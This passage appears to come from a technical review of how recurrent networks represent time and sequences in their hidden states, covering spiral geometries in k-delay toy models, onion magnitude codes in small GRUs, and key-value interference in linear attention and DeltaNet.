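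To check that a spiral is the best shape, Sharma and colleagues trained networks across a fine grid of possible traces and determinants of Wₕ, for delays of 2 and 4. In every case, the network with the lowest loss was a shrinking spiral. With denser inputs, the spiral also turned by less than 90 degrees per step. A turn of 150 degrees gives the same dot products as a turn of 30 degrees, except that the sign flips at every other age. These flips have no effect when inputs average zero, but they make the average output wrong when inputs are positive. As expected, the preference for small turns faded as the inputs became sparser.

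### A ReLU readout and the free half-space

The second model has the same linear recurrence but applies a ReLU to the output. Sharma and colleagues call it a state-space model. There is no simple exact formula for its loss, but if inputs are so sparse that at most one matters at a time, the loss per step is approximately

pν [(ReLU(gₖ) − 1)² + Σₛ≠ₖ ReLU(gₛ)²]

Ages with a negative dot product now cause no projection interference. Their directions lie on the far side of the readout, in a half of the space that Sharma and colleagues call the interference-free space, and the network can pack any number of waiting inputs there. The static toy model benefits from its ReLU in the same way.

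The half-space is free only for isolated inputs. In the worked example, an input is lost if another of equal strength follows two steps later, which happens to 1% of inputs at 99% sparsity and 30% at 70% sparsity. If every step carries an input, the negative dot products outweigh the positive ones, so the output before the ReLU averages −0.68 and the network returns zero most of the time. Dense inputs therefore favour a narrower spiral, in which the dot products of the relevant ages are mostly positive and the output is a blurred average, as in the linear network. Sharma and colleagues suggest the same explanation as speculation.

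Shrinkage involves a similar trade-off. Reducing the factor from 0.7 to 0.5 lowers the echo at age 7 from 24% to 6%, but an input of age 1 then suppresses the answer with four times the answer's strength instead of twice. With a factor of 0.9, the suppression is only 1.2 times the answer's strength, but the echo grows to 66%. Strong shrinkage is therefore worthwhile if collisions are rare.

To look for a transition, Sharma and colleagues trained 1,000 two-neuron networks at each of 200 levels of sparsity, with a delay of 7, and averaged the best 50 at each level. The total turn between ages 0 and 7 jumped from about 90 to about 270 degrees as inputs became sparser, and the spectral radius fell. They also report the single best network out of 100 for several combinations of delay and sparsity:

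| Sparsity | Delay 3: shrinkage factor, total turn | Delay 7: shrinkage factor, total turn |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.76, 82° | 0.89, 94° |
| 70% | 0.56, 269° | 0.91, 107° |
| 90% | 0.47, 270° | 0.87, 265° |
| 97% | 0.45, 270° | 0.80, 256° |
| 99% | 0.43, 270° | 0.76, 248° |

For a delay of 3, the sparse solution is the spiral from the worked example, with 90 degrees per step and somewhat stronger shrinkage. The network with the longer delay switches only at higher sparsity, probably because more inputs share its memory at a given sparsity. The best network for a delay of 5 at 70% sparsity doesn't fit this pattern. It turned by 797 degrees in total, or about 159 degrees per step, so each input nearly reversed direction at every step.

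A delay of 3 is also unusually convenient. Spreading 270 degrees over seven steps gives about 39 degrees per step, so four or five consecutive ages always lie on the readout's side of the plane, although only one of them should. A linear recurrence cannot bunch the others on the far side because it turns the state in the same way at every step. The trained networks instead put the newest inputs, which have the longest vectors, on the far side, and the shorter ones leak into the output.

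### A nonlinear recurrence and abrupt forgetting

The third model also applies a ReLU inside the recurrence:

hₜ = Wₕ ReLU(hₜ₋₁) + Wₓ xₜ

The state is generally no longer a sum of separate contributions. With a single positive input, however, the ReLU can change the state's direction, but the input's strength only scales the result, so each age still has a well-defined direction wₛ in the sparse limit.

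With this extra ReLU, two neurons can solve the delay of 3 perfectly for a lone input. Let Wₓ be (1, 0), let Wₕ have the rows (1, −1) and (1, −0.5), and let the readout be (−2, 0). An input of strength 1 then passes through the states

(1, 0) → (1, 1) → (0, 0.5) → (−0.5, −0.25) → (0, 0)

and the outputs are 0, 0, 0, 1 and 0. At age 3 both coordinates are negative. The readout sees this state before the ReLU acts on it, and the ReLU then sets it to zero, so there is no echo at age 7 or at any other age.

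The networks that Sharma and colleagues trained on sparse inputs learned solutions of this type. The vectors for all the intermediate ages lay in the free half-space, and only wₖ lay outside it. Inputs not yet due for recall often shared the quadrant where both coordinates are positive, since the ReLU leaves such states unchanged. After recalling an input, the network moved it into the negative quadrant and lost it within a step.

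Collisions between inputs still cause errors. When a second input arrives two steps after the first, the hand-built network misses the first entirely, gives a false output of 0.5 one step later, and returns only 0.25 for the second.

All of these geometries come from selected networks. Two-neuron networks are hard to train, and Elhage and colleagues likewise fitted each of their small models several times and kept the best. Sharma and colleagues trained 1,000 networks of each type at 12 combinations of delay and sparsity and applied a rough test for the expected geometry. Depending on the combination, the test was passed by 11% to 31% of the linear networks, 21% to 54% of those with only a ReLU readout, and 8% to 31% of the fully nonlinear ones. The ReLU-readout figures probably understate the true share for short delays, because the test required a shrinkage factor above 0.5, which would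 exclude the best networks in the table above for a delay of 3 and a sparsity of 90% or more.

### More features or more time

So far there was one feature and the delay took up all the capacity. Sharma and colleagues then gave nonlinear two-neuron networks five separate input features at 99% sparsity. The features differed slightly in importance, with weights in the loss that ran from 1 down to 0.89. The best of 100 networks at each delay kept the following:

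| Delay | Features kept | Ages held per feature | Feature-age combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| 3 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 1 | 6 | 6 |

At a delay of 0, the five directions form the pentagon known from the static toy model. As the delay grows, the network drops whole features, usually the less important ones, and keeps the rest for the full delay. At a delay of 3, a second feature would have raised the number of combinations from four to eight.

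Sharma and colleagues describe this strategy as all-or-none. Part of this follows from the task, because a feature that the network holds for only two of three steps never reaches the output at the right time and so doesn't improve performance. The experiment also shows how many features the network gives up for each extra step of delay, at least with two neurons. That number may depend on details of training as well as on capacity, since it comes from one selected network per delay.

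### Larger networks

With ten features and a delay of 2, a network must track 30 combinations of feature and age. Sharma and colleagues trained nonlinear networks with 2, 5 and 10 neurons on this task. The best two-neuron network kept two features and ignored the others. The five-neuron network kept many more, with some interference. The ten-neuron network returned all ten features at the right time with almost no projection interference, and nearly all the other dot products were negative. This is clear evidence of temporal superposition beyond two dimensions, because 30 directions share a ten-dimensional space.

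The largest test used 100 neurons, 75 features and a delay of 2, for 225 combinations. In all 1,000 trained networks, the average dot product between the readouts and the directions that should produce no output was negative, as the theory predicts. For directions that should produce an output, the average was positive in the networks with the lowest loss. In other networks it was negative, so many features probably never reached the output. Sharma and colleagues suspect that the ReLU blocked the training signal in those networks. The problem disappeared when they used a leaky ReLU, which lets a small part of each negative value through.

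These averages support the free half-space, but they give little information about how much the large networks remember. Perfect recall of every feature would require an average output dot product of 1, and the plotted values stay below 0.1, so even the best networks must have dropped most of the 75 features or returned them very weakly. An average can also be negative while many individual dot products are positive. The ten-neuron result is more convincing because it shows each dot product separately.

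### Rediscovery by AI agents

*Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (Du and Chung, 2026) provides an unusual check on these findings. It tests Station, an environment in which several AI agents choose research questions, run experiments and read each other's papers. In one test, the agents received the k-delay task, tools for training networks, and the question of how recurrent networks represent time and balance spatial against temporal memory demands. They had no web access and did not see Sharma and colleagues' results.

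Du and Chung divided the original results into ten findings and had a language model check which ones appeared in the agents' reports with supporting evidence. Over three runs, Station recovered an average of 4.19 findings, while two other automated research systems recovered between 0 and 1.1. Station did better on the linear network and on the trade-off between features and time than on the nonlinear findings. The agents rarely explained how a nonlinear network forgets abruptly.

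This is partial independent support. The agents trained their own networks, so the findings they recovered don't depend on the original code or choice of models. Recovering the trade-off is weaker confirmation than recovering the other findings, because the question hinted at it. The missing findings are hardly evidence against the paper, since the agents spent much of their effort on improving memory performance and often didn't examine the mechanism. One of the ten items also requires finding the jump between dense and sparse geometry in "nonlinear recurrent models", but Sharma and colleagues measured the angles in the model with a linear recurrence and a ReLU readout. A report that described the original result precisely might therefore have failed that item.

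### How far the results carry

The analysis assumes that inputs are independent over time, which is not true of language. Shi and colleagues note that correlated sequences would add further terms to the loss. Correlations can also make interference useful. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026), a study of autoencoders without recurrence, reports that its autoencoder reconstructed the word "Christmas" at a strength of only 0.2 when it appeared alone. Interference from related words improved the reconstruction in 81% of the samples that contained it. A recurrent network trained on text might likewise learn to overlap related inputs of different ages, whereas the theory for independent inputs predicts that it would separate them.

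Sparsity over time is an even stronger assumption for long memories. The free half-space works if the state rarely holds more than one active input. If the probability of an active input at each step is p = 0.01, a memory of 10 steps holds two or more active inputs 0.4% of the time, and a memory of 100 steps does so 26% of the time. A language model's state has to hold information over hundreds or thousands of tokens.

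The task requires recall only after a fixed delay. In a preliminary experiment, Sharma and colleagues drew the delay at random between 0 and 10 and cued the network when to answer. Many of the two-neuron networks then placed a feature's ages along a shrinking line instead of a spiral, so the vector's length partly encoded age, somewhat like the magnitude codes in gated recurrent networks (GRUs) trained to repeat a sequence. Up to seven features often collapsed onto two or three directions. Two neurons are too few to solve the random-delay version properly, so the result mainly suggests that the rotating geometry depends on a predictable recall time.

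There is some evidence that age-dependent directions also appear in less artificial settings. *Geometry of naturalistic object representations in recurrent neural network models* (2024) examined networks on an N-back task, which requires comparing the current object with the one seen N steps earlier. The inputs were representations of naturalistic objects instead of single numbers. The networks kept objects from different times apart in what the paper calls chronological memory subspaces, which is consistent with the state representing both what an input was and when it arrived.

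The "state-space model" of Sharma and colleagues is quite different from Mamba because its matrix Wₕ is the same at every step and can rotate the state. Mamba's decay only shrinks coordinates, so a stored input's coordinates never change sign and its direction within one channel cannot turn by more than 90 degrees, which rules out a sweep of 270 degrees. Mamba's read also has no ReLU, so negative interference reaches the output just as positive interference does. However, Mamba's decay depends on the current token, so a layer can abruptly clear part of its state without a nonlinear recurrence, although this also erases everything else stored in the same coordinates.

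## Networks trained to repeat a sequence

In the k-delay task, a network returns its inputs one at a time and can forget each one as soon as it has returned it. Repeating a sequence after reading all of it is harder, because the state at the end of the input has to contain every symbol and their order. Researchers have described such states as sums of symbol-position pairs, as sets of separate memory slots, and as layers in which several symbols share one direction and differ only in magnitude. None of these copying networks has a residual stream, so the results concern the recurrent state.

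### Sums of symbol-position pairs

In *RNNs implicitly implement tensor-product representations* (2018), McCoy, Linzen and colleagues trained gated recurrent units (GRUs) to copy sequences of one to six digits. A GRU is a recurrent network with gates that control how much of the old state it keeps at each step. An encoder with 60 neurons read the digits from left to right, and a decoder started from the encoder's final state and produced the digits in order. The networks copied new sequences with 99.9% accuracy.

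The hypothesis was that the final state approximates a tensor product representation, a format that Paul Smolensky proposed in 1990. Each symbol has a vector f, called a filler, and each position has a vector r, called a role. The sequence as a whole is then the sum of the outer products fᵢrᵢᵀ. This has the same form as the matrix state S = Σ vᵢkᵢᵀ described earlier, with fillers as values and roles as keys. Since a GRU's state is a vector, McCoy and colleagues added a learned linear map M from the matrix to 60 numbers:

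h ≈ M(Σ fᵢrᵢᵀ)

They fitted f, r and M to minimise the squared distance to the real states. Then they gave the fitted vectors to the original decoder, without retraining it, and measured how often it still produced the right output. The method requires roles to be defined in advance, so they compared several schemes. They also repeated the analysis for networks trained to reverse the sequence, to sort it, or to interleave it by taking digits alternately from the left and right ends.

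| Role of a digit | Copy | Reverse | Interleave | Sort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position from the left | 87% | 6% | 27% | 90% |
| Position from the right | 11% | 99% | 18% | 90% |
| Both positions | 99% | 100% | 99% | 92% |
| The same for every digit | 0% | 0% | 0% | 89% |

A digit's position from the right corresponds to its age, or how long ago the encoder read it, at the end of the input. A linear network with a fixed recurrent matrix can only tell inputs apart by age. The copying GRU mainly used position from the left instead, which suits a decoder that must start with the first digit, whatever the sequence's length. The reversing GRU, whose decoder starts with the last digit, used age. The sorting GRU seems to have discarded most of the information about order, which it didn't need.

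This is good evidence that the copying state is close to a sum of separate contributions, but weaker evidence for outer products. The fillers and roles had 20 numbers each, so with ten digits and six positions, M could assign any vector to each of the 60 digit-position pairs.

The main result also does not establish superposition, because 60 pairs fit into 60 neurons without overlapping. In a further experiment on the reversing network, McCoy and colleagues cut the fillers to three numbers each, and the fitted states still gave 82% accuracy. With six positions, such states span only about 18 dimensions, too few to hold 60 pairs without overlap. Cutting the roles to five numbers, one fewer than the number of positions, lowered accuracy to 67%, and cutting them to four lowered it to 37%. The decoder tolerated overlap between digits much better than overlap between positions. This makes sense,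 since it only has to choose the most likely of ten digits at each position, whereas overlapping positions mix up the order. The original states may have used more dimensions than the fitted ones.

The method worked less well outside these tasks. When both the encoder and the decoder processed the digits in both directions, no scheme exceeded 18%. Those networks copied only 83% of sequences, and it's unclear whether they used an untested scheme or had no consistent code. McCoy and colleagues also fitted the sentence vectors of four published language encoders, including InferSent. They gave InferSent's original and fitted vectors to a classifier of logical relations between sentences. Its answers matched in 77% of cases when the fit used positions counted from the left and in 71% when it used no positions, so word order apparently contributed little to those vectors.

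### Variable memories

A researcher doesn't have to guess the roles if the weights show where the network keeps each input. In *Episodic Memory Theory for the Mechanistic Interpretation of Recurrent Neural Networks*, Karuvally, Delmastro and Siegelmann (2023) tried to find these locations from the weights of plain tanh networks. In their repeat task, the network reads eight vectors, each with eight values of +1 or −1. It then receives only zeros and has to output the sequence over and over.

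The proposed mechanism is the shift register described earlier, closed into a loop. It has eight memory slots, called variable memories, each an eight-dimensional subspace of the state. At every step, the recurrent matrix Wₕ moves the contents of each slot to the one below it, from slot 8 to slot 7 and so on, and moves the contents of slot 1 to slot 8, where the readout reads them.

The readout weights R give the directions of slot 8. Repeated multiplication by the recurrent matrix gives the others:

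Ψ₈ = Rᵀ, Ψₖ = Wₕ⁸⁻ᵏ Ψ₈

Karuvally and colleagues also removed the parts of these directions that lie along eigenvectors of Wₕ with eigenvalues smaller than 1 in absolute value, because activity along those eigenvectors dies out. The slots need not be at right angles, so they used a pseudo-inverse to calculate how much of each slot's directions a state contains.

The loop returns every vector to its starting slot after eight steps, so the eigenvalues of Wₕ should lie at multiples of 45 degrees, with eight at each angle. In networks with 128 neurons and no penalty on large weights, the measured angles differed from these values by 0.0005 radians on average. On three related tasks, in which the network had to compute new vectors from the stored ones, the error was between 0.002 and 0.006. Plots of the raw states showed no obvious pattern, but in the new coordinates the input vectors visibly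 moved from slot to slot. The plots are less decisive than McCoy and colleagues' substitution test, because they don't show what happens to the output when a slot's contents change.

Karuvally and colleagues describe the raw state as a superposition of hidden neurons. This network has polysemantic neurons, but it doesn't need superposition because 64 values fit into 128 neurons without overlap.

Real crowding appeared in two other cases. A network with 64 neurons, exactly as many as the slots require, reached 97% accuracy with a recurrent matrix of lower rank than the theory predicts. Another network had to repeat 16 vectors of five binary values, 80 values in total, but only 63 of its eigenvectors had eigenvalues large enough to sustain a memory. It had probably learned a non-linear code, and its state was no longer readable in slot coordinates. The count of 63 comes from a linear approximation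 around the zero state, so this evidence is only suggestive. The method also assumes that the state is a linear sum of slots, and even in networks with enough room, small errors in the pseudo-inverse can hide the pattern.

### Looking for a subspace for each position

In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) varied how crowded the state was. They trained single GRUs with 48 to 1,024 neurons on sequences of one to nine symbols from an alphabet of 30. After a start signal, each network had to repeat the sequence, receiving each symbol it produced as its next input. This feedback is important, and McCoy and colleagues' decoders did not have it.

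With 30 symbols and nine positions, there are 270 combinations to represent. Csordás and colleagues first guessed that each position has its own linear subspace of the final state, as in the variable memories. To test this, they used interchange interventions, a form of activation patching. Suppose the network has read K D M C in one run and B R A T in another. If the guess is right, replacing the parts of the first state that contain positions 1 and 3 with the corresponding parts of the second should make the network output B D A C.

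They had to learn which parts of the state to swap. They froze the GRU's weights and trained a rotation of the state, and an assignment of each rotated coordinate to one position or to none, so that the swaps produced the right outputs. These swaps worked for the two largest networks and failed for the rest.

The next hypothesis was that the networks store pairs of neighbouring symbols. This would be useful with feedback, because a network that has just output D could look up the stored pair D-M and continue with M. Pairs alone are not enough when D occurs twice, so the network would need another mechanism. Swapping pairs worked for networks with 256 or more neurons, about half the time for those with 128, and almost never for the two smallest networks. This test is easier than the single-symbol test, since any network that passes the single-symbol test must also pass this one.

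The two smallest networks still repeated at least 95% of sequences correctly. Csordás and colleagues found a clue in their update gates. A GRU computes its new state as

hₜ = (1 − zₜ) ⊙ hₜ₋₁ + zₜ ⊙ uₜ

where uₜ is a candidate for the new state and the gate zₜ sets how much of it to write. In the network with 1,024 neurons, the gates of different neurons closed sharply at different positions, so each group of neurons kept the symbol it had last received. In the network with 64 neurons, all the gates closed gradually and together. Gate values of 1, 0.29, 0.10 and 0.04, for example, would give each symbol 0.4 times the weight of the one before. The earliest symbol then has the largest weight, the opposite of the recency effect in a decaying memory.

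### Three symbols in one number

A state with a single number is enough to show how such a code works. Let the symbol A be +1 and B be −1, and multiply each symbol by 0.4 times the factor of the one before it. The sequence A B A becomes

1 − 0.4 + 0.16 = 0.76

To decode it, take the sign of the state, subtract the corresponding symbol, divide by 0.4, and repeat:

- 0.76 is positive, so the first symbol is A. Subtracting 1 leaves −0.24, and dividing by 0.4 gives −0.6.
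- −0.6 is negative, so the second symbol is B. Subtracting −1 leaves 0.4, and dividing by 0.4 gives 1.
- 1 is positive, so the third symbol is A. Subtracting 1 leaves zero.

Taking the sign works because the later symbols combined cannot outweigh the current one. This holds for sequences of any length only if the factor is below 0.5.

Here several features share one direction, and their possible values are enough to identify them. The three symbols can only contribute ±1, ±0.4 and ±0.16, so each sum comes from exactly one combination of contributions, although a linear probe can't find that combination.

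| State | Sequence | Third symbol |
|---|---|---|
| 1.56 | A A A | A |
| 1.24 | A A B | B |
| 0.76 | A B A | A |
| 0.44 | A B B | B |
| −0.44 | B A A | A |
| −0.76 | B A B | B |
| −1.24 | B B A | A |
| −1.56 | B B B | B |

A linear probe on a single number can only multiply it by a constant and compare the result with a threshold. A probe for the first symbol gets all eight sequences right with a threshold at zero. The best probe for the second symbol gets six right. The best probe for the third symbol gets five right, because that symbol alternates from each row of the table to the next.

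Linear regression shows the same pattern. If all eight sequences are equally likely, the state explains 84% of the variance of the first symbol, 13.5% of the second and 2% of the third. These shares add up to 1, as they must for a one-neuron network under the linear memory limit described earlier. The sequential decoder avoids this limit by choosing a definite value for the symbol with the largest remaining contribution at each step, which lets it remove that contribution exactly.

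This code can also be hard to read with more flexible probes. With nine symbols, the last one alternates 511 times along the line, so a probe with one hidden layer would need hundreds of ReLU units to read that symbol directly. The sequential decoder reads it by repeating the same simple step nine times.

### What the small GRUs store

With 30 symbols, the code needs 30 recognisable directions instead of two, and position still determines the size of each contribution. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation, because the decoder has to peel off the outer layers to reach the inner ones. To test for it, they replaced the symbol at position j by adding a vector to the final state:

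h′ = h + sⱼ ⊙ (E[new] − E[old])

sⱼ = gγʲ + βj + b

E has one learned vector for each symbol. The scale sⱼ has one value per neuron, and these values depend on the position through the learned parameters g, γ, β and b. The table below shows how often each intervention produced the intended sequence and the accuracy of a linear probe trained to read the whole sequence from the final state.

| Neurons | Repeats correctly | Swap of single symbols | Swap of pairs | Onion edit | Linear probe |
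|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 95% | 0% | 1% | 83% | 1% |
| 64 | 97% | 0% | 1% | 87% | 1% |
| 128 | 100% | 1% | 54% | 89% | 31% |
| 256 | 100% | 18% | 97% | 91% | 89% |
| 512 | 100% | 91% | 100% | 95% | 97% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 94% | 99% |

When they fixed the parameters so that the scale could no longer change exponentially with position, accuracy dropped to 21%. The edit therefore requires the decay in size.

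Measurements by Csordás and colleagues show that the way networks store position changes more gradually with size than the paper's introduction suggests. There, they write that networks with 48 and 64 neurons store position by magnitude, and those with 128 or more learn a separate linear subspace for each position. But at 128 neurons, swapping single symbols almost always failed and the linear probe read fewer than a third of the sequences, so this network probably used something between the two codes. Clear subspaces for single positions appear only at 512 neurons.

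The onion edit also worked on the large networks. This is consistent with separate subspaces, because each neuron has its own scale for each position, and a set of neurons that are each important for different positions is close to a set of separate subspaces. Success with the onion edit alone is therefore weak evidence for a magnitude code. The case for a magnitude code in the small networks rests on this success together with the failure of the linear methods and the pattern of the gates.

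Csordás and colleagues also trained GRUs that received no feedback while repeating the sequence. The results for 64 neurons are strikingly different:

| Test on 64 neurons | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats correctly | 97% | 100% |
| Linear probe | 1% | 89% |
| Probe with a hidden layer | 4% | 95% |
| Onion probe | 97% | 96% |
| Swap of single symbols | 0% | 37% |
| Swap of pairs | 1% | 95% |
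| Onion edit | 87% | 41% |

The onion probe chooses a symbol and subtracts its scaled vector from the state before moving to the next, as in the worked example. With feedback, the network can do something similar simply by subtracting the symbol it has just produced, which comes back as an input. Without feedback, it would have to determine internally which symbol to remove. Csordás and colleagues trained new GRU decoders on the onion states of the 64-neuron networks. The decoder without feedback recovered 25% of the sequences, and the one with feedback recovered 98%.

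The network without feedback represents 270 combinations in superposition across 64 neurons, and a linear probe still gets whole sequences right 89% of the time. A dot-product readout from a random network of this size would get roughly 60%, according to Frady and colleagues' formula for random codes. Training seems to have found a better geometry here, although it couldn't improve on random codes when the recurrent matrix was fixed.

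With 128 neurons and no feedback, swapping single symbols worked every time. The swap assigns each coordinate to at most one position, so each position has, on average, at most 14 dimensions for 30 symbols. Symbols at the same position must therefore overlap, while different positions stay separate. McCoy and colleagues' fitted states behaved similarly when digits shared dimensions.

Swapping symbols requires subspaces that don't overlap, so it can fail even when the state is linear. With 64 neurons and no feedback, a linear probe could read most sequences, but swapping single symbols worked only 37% of the time. So failed swaps alone would not have shown that the code with feedback was non-linear.

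### Linear to write, non-linear to read

The onion edit adds a vector that depends only on the position, the old symbol and the new one. To the extent that the edit works, an onion state is a sum of vectors, one for each symbol-position pair in the sequence. In the one-number example, replacing a final A with B means subtracting 0.32, whatever the first two symbols are.

McCoy and colleagues' method could therefore, in principle, also fit an onion state. It tests whether the contributions of different positions add up, as they do in an onion state, but not whether a linear readout can separate them. An appendix to their paper includes a version that multiplies fillers and roles neuron by neuron, which is how the onion edit combines symbols and scales. That version worked about as well as outer products on the reversing network when the vectors had 60 numbers. Their copying GRUs probably did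 not learn onion states, however, because the decoders had no feedback and the state was far less crowded.

Csordás and colleagues scored their linear probes on whole sequences, so a probe could have read the first symbol correctly and still scored close to zero. Per-position scores would be useful, because under a magnitude code accuracy should fall steeply from the first symbol to the last.

Steering is also harder to interpret when features share a direction. Researchers often strengthen a feature by adding more of its direction to the state. In the one-number code, increasing the number from 0.76 changes A B A to A A B and then to A A A, so adding more of the direction changes which symbols the state contains instead of strengthening one feature.

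A sparse autoencoder (SAE) could reconstruct these states accurately without revealing the code. For the one-number example, two atoms are enough, one for positive states and one for negative states. The positive atom reconstructs the state for A B A perfectly with an activity of 0.76. The fact that this atom is active identifies the first symbol, but the other two are encoded only in the exact value of its activity. With a separate direction for each symbol, the state for A B A becomes 1.16 times the direction of A plus 0.4 times the direction of B. An SAE with one atom per symbol would correctly indicate that the sequence contains A and B, but the order and the second A would still be encoded only in the exact activities. The sparsity penalty makes this worse because it shrinks the activities, and reducing 1.16 to 1 erases the second A.

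Such losses would barely change the variance explained, the usual measure of reconstruction quality. With nine random symbols and a factor of 0.4, the last five symbols together contribute about 0.07% of the variance, so an SAE could lose all five and still explain 99.9%. A better test would be to pass the reconstruction back to the network, as McCoy and colleagues did with their fitted states, and check whether the network can still repeat the sequence.

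### Is it only a small-network effect?

Magnitude codes appeared only in small GRUs, and larger ones had enough room in their hidden states that they did not need them. Lack of room is only part of the explanation, because networks with 64 neurons and no feedback solved the same task perfectly with states that a linear probe could mostly read. At 48 neurons, the network with feedback repeated 95% of sequences, while the one without feedback did not learn the task well. The onion code thus seems to be an easy solution for a small network with feedback, and at 48 neurons it also works better than what the network without feedback learned.

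Language models receive their own outputs as inputs, so they have the necessary feedback. Csordás and colleagues argue that these models may be under similar pressure, because they represent very many features in relatively few dimensions. Csordás and colleagues also suspect that magnitude codes can arise in other gated networks, in transformers and in state-space models, but they did not test any of these.

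The strongest reason for doubt is that a network can read an onion's contents only in a fixed order. That order suits a task in which the network recalls symbols from first to last, or from last to first. A language model might have to retrieve a name from 300 tokens ago and then one from 20 tokens ago, and it can't remove everything in between each time. A state that decays by more than half at each step would naturally form an onion with the newest symbol outermost, but it would also lose older symbols quickly.

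Numerical precision also limits how many symbols an onion code can store. In the one-number code, the gap between neighbouring states shrinks by a factor of 0.4 with each additional symbol. A single number in bf16, a 16-bit format common in machine learning, can therefore store only about seven binary symbols. Csordás and colleagues found that their networks still learned onion codes easily in bf16, possibly because many neurons hold redundant copies. They did not measure how much these codes can store.

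Later work has treated the result as a counterexample to the idea that networks represent everything linearly, but not yet as a finding about large models. Geiger, Harding and Icard write in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) that nobody had yet found a non-linear representation of a causal variable in a pretrained large language model. Atticus Geiger also co-wrote the onion paper, so this observation doesn't come from a sceptic of its result. The absence of examples is only weak evidence that such representations don't exist, because most of the studies that Geiger and colleagues list set out to find linear structure.

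Allowing any non-linear method creates the opposite problem. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) studied interventions that translate activations into new coordinates, swap some of them and translate back. They proved, under fairly mild assumptions, that every network can be matched to every algorithm that solves its task if the translation can be any invertible function. They then trained flexible translations on language models with random weights, which could not do the task. The swaps still produced the predicted outputs 100% of the time. A successful non-linear intervention therefore shows little about the network's algorithm unless the researcher restricts the intervention's form.

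The onion edit is restricted in this way. For a network with 64 neurons, it has about 2,200 adjustable numbers, while the linear swap, which never worked on the same network, has roughly 2,700 for its rotation and assignment. The onion edit must also use the same learned vector for a symbol at every position, changing only the scale of each neuron.

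## Key-value pairs that overlap in a matrix state

The copying networks in the previous section had to learn how to combine a symbol with its position. Linear attention and related models have a built-in way to combine items, since each token writes the outer product of a value and a key into a matrix state. This makes the interference between stored items easy to calculate. The results below concern the recurrent state, except for one set of residual-stream probes near the end.

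### Five update rules

A layer usually has several heads, each with its own state S. The state is a d_v × d_k matrix, where d_v is the length of a value and d_k is the length of a key. All five designs in the table read the state with y = Sq, but they update it differently. *Gated Delta Networks* (Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh, 2024) compares most of these update rules and introduces the last one.

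| Design | Update | What fades or disappears |
|---|---|---|
| Linear attention | Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + vₜkₜᵀ | Nothing |
| Mamba-2 | Sₜ = αₜSₜ₋₁ + vₜkₜᵀ | Everything, at one rate |
| Gated linear attention | Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ diag(aₜ) + vₜkₜᵀ | Each key coordinate, at its own rate |
| DeltaNet | Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁(I − βₜkₜkₜᵀ) + βₜvₜkₜᵀ | What the state holds along kₜ |
| Gated DeltaNet | Sₜ = αₜSₜ₋₁(I − βₜkₜkₜᵀ) + βₜvₜkₜᵀ | Everything, and more of it along kₜ |

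The layer computes the decay αₜ, a number between 0 and 1, from the current token. In gated linear attention, the decay is a vector of such numbers. A Mamba-2 head can clear its whole state in one step by setting αₜ close to 0, but it can't remove one association and keep the rest.

DeltaNet can make this kind of targeted change. Its rule is easier to follow in the form

Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + βₜ(vₜ − Sₜ₋₁kₜ)kₜᵀ

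A DeltaNet layer reads the value that the state currently returns for the new key, subtracts it from the new value, and adds the difference to the state under that key, scaled by βₜ. If the key has length 1 and βₜ = 1, the new value replaces the old one. Writing the same pair again then changes nothing, whereas linear attention would store it at double strength. Each update is also one step of gradient descent on the error ½‖Skₜ − vₜ‖². Gated DeltaNet decays the state before making the same correction.

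### Two keys 60 degrees apart

Suppose linear attention has stored several pairs with keys of length 1. Reading with the key of pair i gives

S kᵢ = vᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (kⱼ·kᵢ) vⱼ

This is the same crosstalk as in the random networks described earlier, except that each error is now a whole value vector. Only orthogonal keys prevent it for all possible values, and at most d_k keys can be mutually orthogonal.

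The query does not have to equal the key. If the keys are linearly independent, some query is orthogonal to every key except kᵢ and returns vᵢ exactly, but that query depends on all the other stored keys. The limit is still d_k, since no more than d_k keys can be linearly independent.

The following table shows what happens when a layer stores v₁ under k₁ = (1, 0) and then v₂ under k₂ = (0.5, 0.87). The keys are 60 degrees apart, so their dot product is 0.5. The two designs with decay use α = 0.8, and the delta rule is applied at full strength, β = 1.

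| Design | Read with k₁ | Read with k₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Linear attention | v₁ + 0.5v₂ | 0.5v₁ + v₂ |
| Mamba-2 | 0.8v₁ + 0.5v₂ | 0.4v₁ + v₂ |
| DeltaNet | 0.75v₁ + 0.5v₂ | v₂ |
| Gated DeltaNet | 0.6v₁ + 0.5v₂ | v₂ |

DeltaNet returns the second value exactly because it writes v₂ − 0.5v₁ under k₂, which cancels the interference from the first pair. But k₁ overlaps with k₂, so the correction also removes a quarter of v₁ from the first reading. If the two values are orthogonal and have length 1, the total squared error over both readings falls from 0.5 with linear attention to about 0.31. The error for the first pair alone rises from 0.25 to 0.31, because the delta rule reduces overall interference but recalls recent pairs more accurately than earlier ones.

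Writing the two pairs again in turn would halve the remaining error each time, and the state would approach one that returns both values exactly. Text rarely repeats all its associations like this, so a language model mostly has to rely on a single pass. Decay doesn't help the first pair either, because it weakens the old value but leaves the interference from the newer one at full strength.

### Testing the limit

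Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers*, pointed out that at most d_k keys can be orthogonal and tested this limit in trained networks. The title refers to systems from the early 1990s in which one network learns to write outer products into the weights of another. Linear attention does the same, apart from normalisation.

In the first test, a network read a list of pairs with no repeated keys and then had to return the value for one of them. Training minimised the squared error of the returned value. With 64-dimensional keys, errors began to build up at about 60 pairs. Schlag and colleagues then widened the keys with a fixed non-linear function. The simplest version sends each quadrant of a plane to its own coordinate, so that keys in different quadrants can't overlap. With keys widened to 128, 256 and 384 dimensions, errors started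 when the number of pairs was close to the number of dimensions. The state also grows in proportion to the width of the keys.

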